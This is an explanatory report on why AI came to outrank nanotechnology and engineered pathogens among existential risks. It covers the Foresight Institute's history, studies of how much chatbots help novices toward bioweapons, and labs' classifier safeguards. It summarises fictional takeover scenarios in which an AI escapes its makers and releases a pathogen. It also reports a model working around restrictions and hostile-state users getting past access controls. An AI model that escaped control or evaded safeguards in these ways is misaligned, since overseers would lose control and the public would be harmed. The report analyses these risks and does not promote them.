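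This account helps explain the order, at least among newcomers. A student who enters the field this way hears the case for AI in detail and may never hear one for nanotechnology. But the founders formed their views before such campus groups or prizes existed, so they must have had other reasons.

Dejan Grba, an artist and scholar in Belgrade, reviews speculation about AI more broadly in *Insidious Imaginaries* (2025). Grba writes that most researchers on existential risk are white men from wealthy Western countries, and that science fiction has given generations of engineers their ideas about thinking machines. Grba also argues that talk of extinction serves the AI industry. Leading companies warn that advanced AI could be catastrophic, then say that only companies with strong internal controls, such as themselves, should get a license to build it.

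*Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025), a position paper for the nonprofit AlgorithmWatch, gives another reason why a focus on superintelligence might suit investors. Profits are safe if a superintelligence stays under control and no longer matter if it does not. Companies can therefore fund research on the distant danger and still avoid responsibility for the harm their products do now.

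Such motives may have influenced what executives said in the 2020s, but in 2004 Yudkowsky had hardly any such industry to protect. Self-interest would also have given a software billionaire a good reason to prefer biosecurity, because strict rules on DNA orders would cost a software company almost nothing, while strict rules on AI could cost it a great deal.

### Computing people who feared nanotechnology

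Training in computing alone cannot explain why the order changed, because people with much the same training as those who later worried about AI did not put it first in 2000. Bill Joy had helped build Sun Microsystems, and Kurzweil's talk of intelligent robots first alarmed him, but he feared nanotechnology and engineered disease as well, and disease later became his main concern. Yudkowsky, a programmer who was designing AI, feared nanoweapons more than AI. Many of Drexler's other readers also worked with computers, including the cryptographer Hal Finney, who thought Freitas had made gray goo sound too easy to stop.

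Background may have mattered more once deep learning began to work. A programmer could read the new papers and start on a research problem within months, but would have needed years of study to contribute much on pathogens. This probably helps explain why far more committed effective altruists worked on AI than on biosecurity in the late 2010s, although secrecy about biological dangers may also have kept people away. Differences in funding don't easily explain the gap, because donors were funding both fields about equally.

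### What the money changed

The founders' fears are unlikely to have come from donors, because they predate the donations. Yudkowsky had concluded by 2004 that a superintelligence could kill everyone, at least a year before Thiel's first matching offer. Bostrom described the paperclip machine in 2003, two years before Martin's gift. Bostrom's institute turned toward AI in the early 2010s, before it received money from Musk or its large grant from Open Philanthropy.

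Money made in computing also went to biosecurity and infectious disease. Open Philanthropy made biosecurity its top priority among catastrophic risks in 2014. In 2023 it gave the research organization RAND $5.5 million for work on the risks of advanced AI and then, within two months, $10 million for biosecurity, according to reporting quoted in Naked Capitalism's *“Effective Altruism” Network Infiltrates Congress, Federal Agencies* (2023). The second grant may not have been wholly separate from AI, because, according to the same reporting, biosecurity overlaps with concern about AI models that could help people make biological weapons. Bill Gates is a clearer case. He made his fortune in software and praised *Superintelligence*, but his foundation has spent far more on infectious disease than on AI safety.

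Donors could still have influenced the order without changing anyone's mind, by keeping some groups going while others faded. Thiel's first offer to the Singularity Institute was about 45 times what the Institute for Molecular Manufacturing took in in all of 2013. When deep learning made people curious about the dangers of AI, Yudkowsky's group had staff, an active forum and years of published arguments. Hardly anyone was being paid to make a similar case about nanotechnology.

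This is the most plausible version of the sociological explanation but also the hardest to test. Thiel and Tallinn may have chosen AI because they understood computers, or because assemblers had not been built when predicted. The lack of assemblers might have led a donor with no background in computing to make the same choice.

### People outside the circle

Fear of intelligent machines is much older than these donors. Beard and Torres trace the idea that autonomous machines might cause a catastrophe to an 1863 essay by Samuel Butler. According to Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned in 1960 that machines might dominate people as they grew more capable. Neither man ranked AI against germs or nanomachines, but their writings show that people could develop this fear without Silicon Valley money.

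Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of deep learning, were prominent researchers long before these donors took an interest in AI. Both signed the 2023 statement that called AI an extinction risk. Both had also signed the Future of Life Institute's 2015 letter, so they had probably known the arguments for years and did not come to the idea entirely on their own. But they became publicly alarmed only after they saw what programs like ChatGPT could do, which suggests that evidence about the technology influenced them more than the community did.

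Hinton and Bengio are only a partial test of whether background decided the order. They are outsiders to the transhumanists and their donors, but they too spent their careers in computing. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with them for the same line of research, thinks the fear is premature, so their shared background evidently did not settle the question for any of them.

The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament provide a better comparison, since few of them had attended an effective altruism meetup. They too ranked AI as the most likely cause of extinction, though their estimate was about an eighth of the AI experts'. They had seen earlier estimates, some from inside the movement, so they were not fully independent either. Still, belonging to the movement seems to have affected the size of the AI estimate more than whether AI ranked first.

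Second place looks less secure, because the superforecasters gave it to nuclear war instead of engineered pathogens.

### When an origin counts against a belief

A belief can be true even if people hold it because of their backgrounds. Physicists who had worked on the atomic bomb founded the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 1945 to warn the public about nuclear weapons. They worried before most other people did because their work had taught them what the bomb could do. Programmers might similarly notice a real danger from AI early because they understand computers.

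An origin should lower confidence when it would have produced the same belief whether or not the belief was true. Suppose a reader starts out thinking it equally likely that AI is or is not the greatest risk, and then hears an expert say that it is. How far the reader should move depends on how often such an expert would say so in each case. The figures here are invented:

| Chance the expert says so if AI is the greatest risk | Chance the expert says so if it is not | Reader's confidence afterward |
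|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 80% |
| 80% | 60% | 57% |
| 80% | 80% | 50% |

The last row describes an expert whose background or salary completely determines their answer. The reader learns nothing from this expert, so the reader's confidence in the claim stays at 50 percent. It doesn't fall below that because an expert's bias isn't evidence that the claim is false.

Agreement also counts for less when people have learned from one another. Three experts of the kind in the first row should raise the reader's confidence to about 98 percent if they reached their views separately, but leave it at 80 if two of them adopted the view of the third. The writers on AI risk are less independent of one another than a reader might assume from how many there are. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes how they built an intellectual world of their own outside the universities, and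 Campos and Schiff mention the complaint that the field is a "near-monoculture".

These doubts apply much more to probabilities than to arguments. Anyone can consider whether a hostile AI could search for survivors in a way that a virus cannot, regardless of who funded the person who first pointed this out. But Ord's 1 in 10 estimate for AI is a personal judgment that readers cannot retrace step by step, so they have to rely partly on Ord. Such estimates also come from a selected group, because people who find the case for AI risk weak are less likely to join the field and be asked.

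Funding can also weaken the arguments if it discourages objections. Beard and Torres suggest that some researchers may have withheld criticism of effective altruism for fear that money would go elsewhere. Readers cannot check an argument against objections that researchers were afraid to publish.

The same test applies to people who dismiss the danger. Investors in AI would profit if governments did not worry about the danger. AlgorithmWatch, which campaigns about the harm AI systems do now, would probably get more attention if officials thought less about superintelligence. Superforecasters who made their names predicting elections may be too slow to expect unprecedented events. These are reasons to treat their confidence with the same caution as Bostrom's or Yudkowsky's, though they do not show that anyone is wrong about AI.

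## How did the Foresight Institute move from nanotechnology to AI safety?

The Foresight Institute was interested in AI from the start, but it began annual meetings on the risks of AI only in 2017 and grants for AI safety in 2023. Both times, others had taken up the subject first. The institute is a useful case because its founders had built their reputations on nanotechnology and had good reason to keep ranking it first among risks. It still supports work on molecular manufacturing, so it didn't turn to AI out of a belief that assemblers were impossible.

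### Conferences and prizes

Christine Peterson and Eric Drexler founded the institute in 1986, the year Drexler published *Engines of Creation*, and James Bennett sat on its first board. They wanted to bring about the technologies in the book and to work out in advance how to avoid accidents, misuse and arms races. Drexler had also written about AI, because he expected complex nanomachines to need automated design. *The Ultimate Manufacturing Technology*, a Foresight Institute history from about 2017, gives a central place in this vision to molecular manufacturing and artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work. The institute was already holding AI workshops by 2017, so the history may overstate AI's importance in 1986.

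The first conference, in October 1989, brought 150 invited scientists and engineers to a hotel in Palo Alto. A DuPont researcher presented a protein designed from scratch, and Drexler outlined a design for an assembler. Bill Joy asked what people could do with a trillion processors and admitted he had trouble imagining it. Other speakers discussed how to control self-replicating machines and whether society would be wise enough to use them, according to Foresight Institute's *1989*. The physicist Steven Chu, a recent Nobel laureate, gave the keynote at the 1998 conference. MIT Technology Review's *Moses of the Nanoworld* (1999) called that meeting a raging success but raised the possibility that the science would leave Drexler behind.

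The institute has awarded the Feynman Prize since 1993 for work toward building things with atomic precision. The first winner was a doctoral student who had modeled a tool for pulling hydrogen atoms off a surface. In 1996 two entrepreneurs offered a separate $250,000 prize to the first team to build both a nanometer-scale robotic arm and a nanometer-scale computing device, but nobody had won it two decades later. Two winners of the regular prize, Fraser Stoddart and David Baker, later received Nobel Prizes in Chemistry. The institute was good at spotting important chemistry, but neither Nobel was for anything close to an assembler.

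### What the guidelines ruled out

In February 1999 twelve people, including Drexler, Peterson and Bennett, met in Monterey, California, to draft safety guidelines for molecular nanotechnology. They were still debating whether the draft was ready when Joy's essay appeared in April 2000. The Foresight Institute invited Joy to discuss the draft in May, and its *Foresight Publishes Guidelines for Development of Nanotechnology* (2000) announced the guidelines' release in June.

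The most important rule was that developers must not build replicators able to copy themselves in "a natural, uncontrolled environment". The Foresight Institute also discouraged replicators that could evolve, and suggested several safeguards for any that people did build:

- They should need an artificial fuel or "vitamin" that does not exist in nature.
- They should copy themselves only while they receive instructions by broadcast.
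- They should stop working on a set date.
- They should leave a record that inspectors can trace.
- They should encrypt their own blueprints.

Encrypting the blueprints of self-replicating machines was meant to keep the machines from evolving. When a bacterium miscopies its DNA, the change is often small, and occasionally the altered bacterium does better than the original. If a machine's blueprint is properly encrypted, a single copying error scrambles the decoded plan, so the faulty copy should not work at all.

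The guidelines were voluntary, an approach encouraged by the US rules on genetic engineering, which privately funded laboratories had followed without being required to. The guidelines did not endorse a treaty, because a 99.99 percent effective ban would still leave the technology to the 0.01 percent who ignored it. That argument applies equally to voluntary rules, which depend even more on people's willingness to obey. The guidelines also did much less to prevent arms races than accidents, since a factory that made missiles would not break the rules on replication.

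After Drexler and Phoenix published their factory design in 2004, the Foresight Institute went further, saying that manufacturing systems should use no self-replicating machines. Neil Jacobstein, who led the revisions to the institute's guidelines, acknowledged in *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development* (2006) that determined terrorists might still engineer replicators that could spread in the wild, though with considerable difficulty. He also wrote that open discussion of long-term risks and possible regulation had made the guidelines harder to accept.

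### The years as Foresight Nanotech Institute

In May 2005 the organization renamed itself the Foresight Nanotech Institute. Its president, Scott Mize, said it had largely succeeded in educating people about nanotechnology and would now concentrate more on near- and medium-term uses. Foresight Institute's *Foresight Nanotech Institute Adopts New Mission* (2005) lists six goals, including clean energy, clean water and space development. Mize hoped this would attract a broader range of allies. The new focus also brought the institute closer to the kind of nanotechnology the US government was funding.

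The Foresight Institute still pursued its older goal of molecular manufacturing. From 2005 to 2007 it worked with Battelle, a research nonprofit, on a plan for getting there from existing laboratory methods. Sun Microsystems, the company Joy had cofounded, helped pay for the work.

The institute was also growing closer to people who worried about AI. In October 2008 it was a partner in the Singularity Summit, a conference on smarter-than-human intelligence organized by Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute. By February 2009 it had dropped "Nanotech" from its name and appointed J. Storrs Hall, a computer scientist who wrote about both nanotechnology and machine ethics, as president. Foresight Institute's *Nanotechnology Public Interest Group Appoints Dr. J. Storrs Hall President* (2009) describes the institute's subjects as nanotechnology, AI, biotechnology and similar developments.

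### AI first, as the adult

Before another Singularity Summit, apparently the one in 2009, the institute's blog post *Nanotech and AI* asked whether AI or nanotechnology would come first. The post is unsigned, but Hall almost certainly wrote it, since its author recalls working on AI at Rutgers University, where Hall had been a researcher. The author guessed that "real AI" was about a decade away and "real nanotech" a decade beyond that. In 1999, Yudkowsky had expected nanotechnology to come first.

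Hall had already given the institute's supporters the same forecast in *Foresight — with Peripheral Vision*. He thought both fields had gone wrong when money drew researchers toward immediate applications. A chess program does not help anyone build a better AI, and a new material does not help anyone build a molecular factory. Both fields lacked "autogeny", his word for a system's ability to produce or improve systems like itself. He saw signs that researchers in both fields were returning to this problem, but he admitted that his dates were speculative.

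The blog post expressed less worry about AI than about nanotechnology. It compared giving people nanotechnology to giving children loaded guns, and warned that the world could end up with nanoweapons but no nanofactories. It said AI could be different "if we build it right", because it would be like giving the children an adult. Yudkowsky had given up a similar hope years earlier.

A conference in January 2010 covered nanotechnology and AI together. Foresight Institute's *Foresight 2010* explains that both might grow by using their own output to produce more. Economies had grown by at most 7 percent a year since the Industrial Revolution, while computing power had grown by up to 70 percent. At those rates, an economy doubles in about ten years and computing power in about 16 months. The organizers wanted to know what would happen if factories and intellectual work began to grow as fast as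 computing. A speaker from the Singularity Institute talked about designing friendly AI, but the danger of AI was not the main subject.

For the next few years, the Foresight Institute's conferences and workshops were mostly about atomic precision and its uses in energy and medicine. Meanwhile, Bostrom's institute at Oxford was turning toward AI. Sandberg dates this turn to a conference in January 2011, where Demis Hassabis of the new company DeepMind spoke and some participants read an early draft of *Superintelligence*. The Foresight Institute returned to AI in 2016 with a workshop on using it to speed up science.

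### Strategy meetings on a small budget

The institute held its first annual strategy meeting on AGI in 2017, two years after the Puerto Rico conference had made the subject respectable. Duettmann (2017) reports in *Artificial General Intelligence* that participants discussed cybersecurity, near-term problems with AI, and cooperation between developers on the way to AGI. The second meeting was about coordination among the great powers. *Artificial General Intelligence* describes that meeting and was written by Duettmann, Afanasjeva and colleagues (2020), several of whom worked at the Future of Humanity Institute or the Future of Life Institute. The meetings took place just after effective altruism conferences in the San Francisco Bay Area, so the institute was drawing on an existing community.

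These events were cheap. In its 2018 fundraising letter, *Accelerating Toward Futures of Existential Hope*, the Foresight Institute asked for $30,000 to expand the AGI meetings and $50,000 for technical workshops on molecular machines and pollution. It requested $190,000 in total, which it described as much less than other nonprofits in the field operated on.

Allison Duettmann, who became president after that letter, later explained on an online forum how the Foresight Institute chose its subjects. It weighed how much attention an important problem already received against how much its members could contribute. When many other groups took up AI governance, it moved to computer security for AI, where it had experts. In about 2023, most of its fellowships, prizes, workshops and seminars were still in molecular nanotechnology, partly because the field received little attention. That neglect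 had not been enough to persuade Open Philanthropy to fund nanotechnology.

### Brain emulation as a route to AI safety

In 2023 the institute held a workshop on whole brain emulation, or uploading a mind to a computer. Anders Sandberg, who had cowritten a plan for the technology in 2008, chaired it and later wrote that many of the speculative ideas from a 2007 workshop had become practical.

The argument for emulation was that an emulation would think like a person, so people might understand it better and more easily give it human values. If emulations came before AGI, or at least alongside it, they might make a badly designed AGI less dangerous. Foresight Institute's *Exciting announcement launching our grant for underexplored approaches to AI safety* calls this a "re-ordering of technology arrival".

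Yudkowsky had objected in 2000 that uploading would come too late. The institute responded by looking for simpler "lo-fi" emulations, which use deep learning on records of a person's behavior and brain activity instead of copying the whole brain. These might arrive sooner, but the less of the brain they copy, the more they resemble an ordinary AI trained on human examples, which weakens the reason for trusting them.

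### Grants and hubs

In August 2023 the Foresight Institute started a grant program for neglected approaches to AI safety, citing the possibility that AGI would come sooner. The first three areas were brain emulation and related neurotechnology, computer security, and ways for many AI systems to coexist safely. *New funding category open in Foresight's AI safety grants* added a fourth, the automation of research and forecasting. The table shows how much Foresight planned to give.

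| Announcement | Planned grants per year | Subjects |
|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | $1–1.2 million | Three areas of AI safety |
| Later expansion | $1.5–2 million | Four areas of AI safety |
| January 2025 | $4.5–5.5 million | Four areas of AI safety |
| Program for the AI hubs | About $3 million | AI safety, longevity and nanotechnology |

The January 2025 figure comes from Foresight Institute's *AI Safety Grant RFP* (2025), and the last figure comes from the institute's answers to applicants, as copied on the grants site Granted AI. Even at its highest, the program's funding was under 2 percent of what Coefficient Giving spent on AI safety in 2025.

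In 2026 the institute opened hubs in San Francisco and Berlin, where researchers can get office space, computing power and grants. Its call for proposals, *AI for Science & Safety Nodes*, which closed in October 2026, typically offers grants of $30,000 to $100,000. Reviewers judge applications partly by how much the proposed work could reduce existential risk from AI, and they want concrete results within one to three years.

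The 2026 call reverses one of the guidelines from 2000, which would have limited the tools of molecular manufacturing to responsible developers who had agreed to the rules. The institute now wanted communities to own their own computers, and required grantees to publish their code and data openly. It worries both that AI will be destructive and that a few companies or governments will control it. Spreading the technology helps prevent such control but could make misuse easier, which was Joy's fear about all three GNR technologies. The change is partly reasonable, because small private clusters are far weaker than the largest AI companies' data centers, and nobody can confine a technology that more than a billion people already use. In 2000 Joy had also suggested requiring nanotechnology developers to carry insurance, and the 2026 call includes projects on a similar idea, insurance for AI.

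The institute still funds nanotechnology, though with smaller grants than AI safety. It also still awards the annual Feynman Prize, and the 2026 call lists "automated nanotechnology" among the sciences that a safe transition to advanced AI would make possible. In November 2026, Peterson was interim president and Bennett was a director, forty years after they helped start the organization.

### Drexler at Oxford

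Drexler made a similar move, but at Bostrom's institute in Oxford, where he was taking part in seminars by 2012. He was still working mainly on nanotechnology. In his 2013 book *Radical Abundance*, he argued that atomically precise manufacturing could make goods plentiful and cheap, and tried to separate it from the popular image of swarming nanobots. *Nano-solutions for the 21st century* (Drexler and Pamlin, 2013) presented the technology as an answer to global problems, after three years of workshops in China, India, the United States and elsewhere. Pamlin later cowrote the 2015 list of twelve risks.

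In 2019 Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence*, a report for the Oxford institute, questioned the usual picture of a superintelligence as a single agent with its own long-term goals. He expected AI to develop as a growing collection of services, each of which does a limited task, such as translating a text or designing a circuit. One of these services would develop new ones. Together they could do everything a superintelligence could, and improve quickly, even if no single system had the goal of taking over the world.

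This resembles his answer to gray goo. In 2004 he replaced the free-living replicator with a factory whose parts are harmless on their own, and in 2019 he tried to replace the independent AI agent with a set of limited tools. The 2019 proposal has the same weaknesses, since nobody has to choose the safer design, and safe services can still help a government make weapons. The incentives are worse for AI, because specialists thought a free-living replicator would have almost no commercial value, whereas AI agents are useful enough that companies sell them widely.

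### Did the institute lead or follow?

The Foresight Institute was early to take AI seriously as a technology but late to treat it as a leading danger. The first post on its blog, in May 2000, announced a new version of Yudkowsky's *Coding a Transhuman AI*, about how to build a self-improving machine. The blog still described AI as a possible guardian about five years after Yudkowsky had given up that belief, and the institute's AGI meetings began three years after *Superintelligence* came out.

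Money explains the size of the Foresight Institute's move into AI safety better than it explains why the institute chose AI. The institute said in 2023 that it had "received funding" for its AI safety grants, and it could hardly have given away $1 million a year from its 2018 budget. But in 2009 it had already chosen a president who worked on AI, and it started the AGI meetings in 2017, when it was asking supporters for sums as small as $20,000. An organization that simply followed donors would also have dropped molecular manufacturing, which had almost no donors. The clearest sign that the institute adapted to money is its change of name in 2005, which took it further into nanotechnology.

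## Are engineered pathogens and nanotechnology now counted as part of AI risk?

People who study the dangers of AI now often count engineered pathogens among them, though most lists of existential risks also have a separate entry for biological threats. Nanotechnology has no entry of its own on most lists and comes up mainly as something a very advanced AI might build.

A person could cause a catastrophe with either technology by using an AI to make a weapon, or an AI could make one and use it against people. Nielsen (2024) argues in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* that who is in control matters less than how much power the AI provides, since a perfectly obedient system could help a dictator or a doomsday cult do enormous damage. The distinction still matters for evidence, because researchers can give volunteers a chatbot and measure how much it helps them, but they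 have no comparable test for an AI that attacks people on its own.

### Do chatbots help novices?

Early tests found little effect from AI. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, describes an OpenAI test in which 100 people did at most slightly better with GPT-4 than with the internet alone. It also describes a RAND exercise that found no significant difference between attack plans made with and without AI.

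Newer models helped more with planning. *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025), from the AI company Anthropic, describes trials in which people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Specialists then graded the plans. Those written with Claude Opus 4, then Anthropic's best model, scored about 2.5 times as high as those written with only the internet, according to *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026).

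AI also helped novices do far better on biology problems that can be solved at a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested 57 people on eight sets of questions related to biosecurity. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without. Specialists answered four of the sets without AI, with only 15 to 30 minutes per question, and novices with AI beat them on three. The models often scored higher alone than with a novice, so the novices were not making full use of the models' abilities.

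In a real laboratory, the advantage nearly disappeared. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, randomly assigned 153 people with minimal laboratory experience to work with or without AI for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The AI group used leading models with their safety filters switched off. The tasks modeled the main steps of making a virus, without using a dangerous one. Of the 77 people with AI, 4 finished the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model.

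This result is weaker evidence of safety than it appears. So few people finished that the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.7 to 2.6. On the other hand, the researchers supplied a working laboratory and all the materials, which an attacker would have to obtain.

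The models' mistakes also held people back. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the AI group's conversations and notebooks for one task and found that only 29 people had used both the right materials and the right method. The success rate among people with a workable plan was therefore as high as 41 percent. The original analysis had counted 56 people as choosing the right materials, of whom only 12, or 21 percent, succeeded, so a lack of practical skill had seemed to be the main obstacle. Models from 2026 no longer made several of the mistakes that had misled the people without a workable plan.

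Specialists still disagree about how much an attacker's inexperience protects against misuse. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (2026) that the simplest route to misuse takes only basic laboratory skills. The 2025 trial suggests that even basic skills are hard to learn in eight weeks, but a determined attacker could take longer or recruit someone who already has them.

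### Safeguards without proof

Anthropic and OpenAI adopted safeguards against biological weapons before anyone had shown that the safeguards were necessary. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with stricter protections because it could no longer rule out that the model would help people with basic scientific training make such weapons. Programs called classifiers monitor questions and answers and block a narrow range of dangerous material. Anthropic also pays outsiders to find ways around the classifiers, and has more than 100 security controls against theft of the model.

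That July, OpenAI put its ChatGPT agent in its "High" category for biological and chemical risk, the first time it had done so for any product, according to Fortune (2025). OpenAI called this a precaution and said it had no definitive evidence that the product could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. It later treated GPT-5 the same way.

The restrictions became much broader in 2026. Anthropic released one new model in two forms, Claude Mythos 5 for approved users and Claude Fable 5 for the public. At first, a filter blocked Fable 5 from answering almost all biology questions and passed them to a less capable model. In August, Anthropic narrowed the filter, which cut these transfers by about 85 percent, according to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026).

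Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next version, published in September, distinguishes two levels of danger. Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty, that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It did not think the model could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon, because the model had few original ideas and made mistakes that only specialists tended to catch. The second level matters more for extinction because, although a known disease could kill millions, the argument that a plague could kill everyone usually depends on a new disease.

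Filters on chatbots do not block every way of using AI to develop biological weapons. According to Bettelheim and Owens (2026), in *How AI makes biological research more dangerous*, Anthropic disclosed in September that it had disrupted five possible attempts to use its models in ways that could support biological weapons. Anthropic did not take the cases as a sign that an attack was near, but it said that research efforts linked to hostile states routinely got around its access controls. Bettelheim and Owens also cite university researchers who warn that developers often release specialized biological models without basic safety tests.

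Companies have also begun to compare their models with existing models instead of with the internet. Before releasing its model Beam, Reflection ran a small planning trial that compared it with Kimi K3, another company's model. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) says that the results were not statistically significant. This comparison is a sensible way to measure the risk one more release adds. But if every company compares its model with the last one released, each increase can look small while the total danger keeps growing.

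### What forecasters expect

The Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 biology and biosecurity specialists and 22 generalist forecasters how AI might change the risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median specialist put the risk at 0.3 percent a year, or 1.5 percent if AI reached certain abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. Zhang and colleagues report that by 2025 the leading model had outscored 94 percent of individual virologists on a test of this kind.

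The institute also surveyed 77 forecasters and specialists before they learned the results of the laboratory trial, and 65 of them answered again afterward. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that the median respondent had expected 27 percent of the AI group to finish, about five times the actual share. Virologists were furthest off, with a median of 40 percent. Among the 65, the median estimate of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 fell only from 0.3 to 0.2 percent, which is a reasonable response to one trial of models that were already aging. For the case in which a later trial found that AI made novices five times as likely to succeed, the respondents gave a median estimate of 0.7 percent.

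All these forecasts concern outbreaks that could be far smaller than COVID-19. The forecasts support treating AI as a cause of biological disasters, but they don't show how much AI adds to the risk of extinction.

### When the AI is the attacker

In Yudkowsky's 2008 scenario, the AI's first important weapon is nanotechnology. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), which he wrote with MIRI president Nate Soares, the AI uses biology first. The AI, called Sable, escapes its makers' control and secretly releases an engineered virus that gives people cancer. Enough people survive to keep the economy running, and they rely on AI to treat the sick and replace lost workers. Sable builds advanced molecular machines later, once it has become much more intelligent. Yudkowsky and Soares present this as one illustration and do not expect events to follow it closely.

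*AI 2027*, a scenario that the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and several colleagues published in April 2025, also includes engineered pathogens. In one of its two endings, an AI that already controls a large robot economy uses them to kill most people and sends drones after the survivors.

Replacing nanomachines with a virus makes the beginning of such a story easier to believe, because viruses exist and assemblers do not. The two newer stories also address Vermeer's point that an AI must be able to keep itself running once people are gone. Sable keeps people alive while it still needs them, and the AI in *AI 2027* waits until it has robots. But both depend on a long period in which people put machines in charge of more and more of the economy, which gives people time to notice that something is wrong.

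Scenarios cannot show how likely any of this is. Nielsen points out that if people can describe a path to extinction in detail, it does not take superhuman intelligence to find it. A convincing story about a virus is therefore also a reason to fear human attackers, and nobody may have imagined an AI's most dangerous plan. Observations of real systems are still far from either story. When Anthropic monitored its own use of Mythos 5.1, it found rare cases in which the model worked around restrictions, but the model did so to finish a user's task, not to pursue a goal of its own.

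### Could AI revive molecular manufacturing?

If AI greatly speeds up research, it could make assemblers a nearer danger again. Nielsen takes this possibility seriously and argues that something like gray goo has already happened twice, when life began and when early organisms filled the air with oxygen.

AI would help most with design and calculation, but molecular manufacturing has lacked experiments more than designs. At the pace estimated in the 2022 forum post, the remaining work would take about 315 years, or about 32 if AI made all of it ten times as fast. If AI sped up only half the work by that much and left slow experiments as they were, the total would still be more than 170 years. Robots that ran experiments day and night could remove part of that delay, though Nielsen expects new bottlenecks to replace the old ones.

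Protein design will probably benefit first from AI-driven research, because AI is already good at it and it has immediate uses in medicine. This favors the biological route to molecular machines that Drexler preferred, but it could also help people design pathogens. AI-driven research might therefore raise the risk from biology well before it revives the risk from assemblers.

A late revival could still be dangerous if it happened quickly. 80,000 Hours warns that automated research might produce new weapons faster than people could develop defenses. Gubrud's argument about arms races would then apply again, and rival governments would have less time to reach an agreement.

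### One pandemic under two headings

A pandemic that someone creates with AI could count as an AI disaster, a biological disaster or both, and the choice can change which risk ranks first. Suppose, with invented figures, that humanity faces three separate risks of extinction this century:

- 2 percent from AI without any pathogen
- 1 percent from pathogens without any help from AI
- 2 percent from pathogens made with AI

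| Where AI-made pathogens count | AI | Biology | Sum of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under AI | 4% | 1% | 5% |
| Under biology | 2% | 3% | 5% |
| Under both | 4% | 3% | 7% |

The true total is 5 percent in every row. AI is the largest risk in the first and third rows and biology is the largest in the second, although nobody has changed their mind about any danger.

Counting the shared risk under both AI and pandemics is reasonable for someone deciding what to prevent, because either safer AI or a good defense against disease could stop the same pandemic. In the Forecasting Research Institute's figures, the annual risk of a large epidemic is 1.5 percent if AI reaches the abilities in its scenario, and AI accounts for 1.2 points of that. Perfect safeguards on AI would remove those 1.2 points, while a perfect defense against epidemics would remove all 1.5. These benefits overlap, so adding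 them together would overstate the total.

Published rankings treat the overlap differently. Ord's 1 in 10 estimate was for "unaligned" AI, so a plague that terrorists made with an AI that followed their instructions would presumably belong under his figure for engineered pandemics. 80,000 Hours considers AI an existential threat partly because people could use it to design new biological weapons, but it has also listed biological risks as a separate problem.

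Most surveys no longer list nanotechnology separately, so any danger from assemblers that an AI builds is counted under AI by default. Someone who still feared nanoweapons as much as Bostrom did in 2002, but expected AI to invent them, would now give a high estimate for AI and no separate estimate for nanotechnology.

### Why keep biology separate?

The best reason to keep a separate category for biology is that many defenses work whatever the source of a disease. Stockpiled masks, early detection and fast vaccine production help protect people from a natural virus, a laboratory leak, a terrorist's weapon or a pathogen that an AI designed. A government can invest in them without first deciding whether AI is dangerous.

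Safeguards on AI models cover fewer cases than masks and vaccines, since they do nothing about natural outbreaks or weapons programs that don't use those models. They are still worth having, because masks and vaccines would not stop an AI that used a weapon other than a pathogen, and only the companies that run the models can filter what the models output.

Treating biology purely as an AI problem could also weaken defenses against disease. Anthropic narrowed its filter in August 2026 but said the public version of its best model was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. It was still working on ways to give more scientists access.
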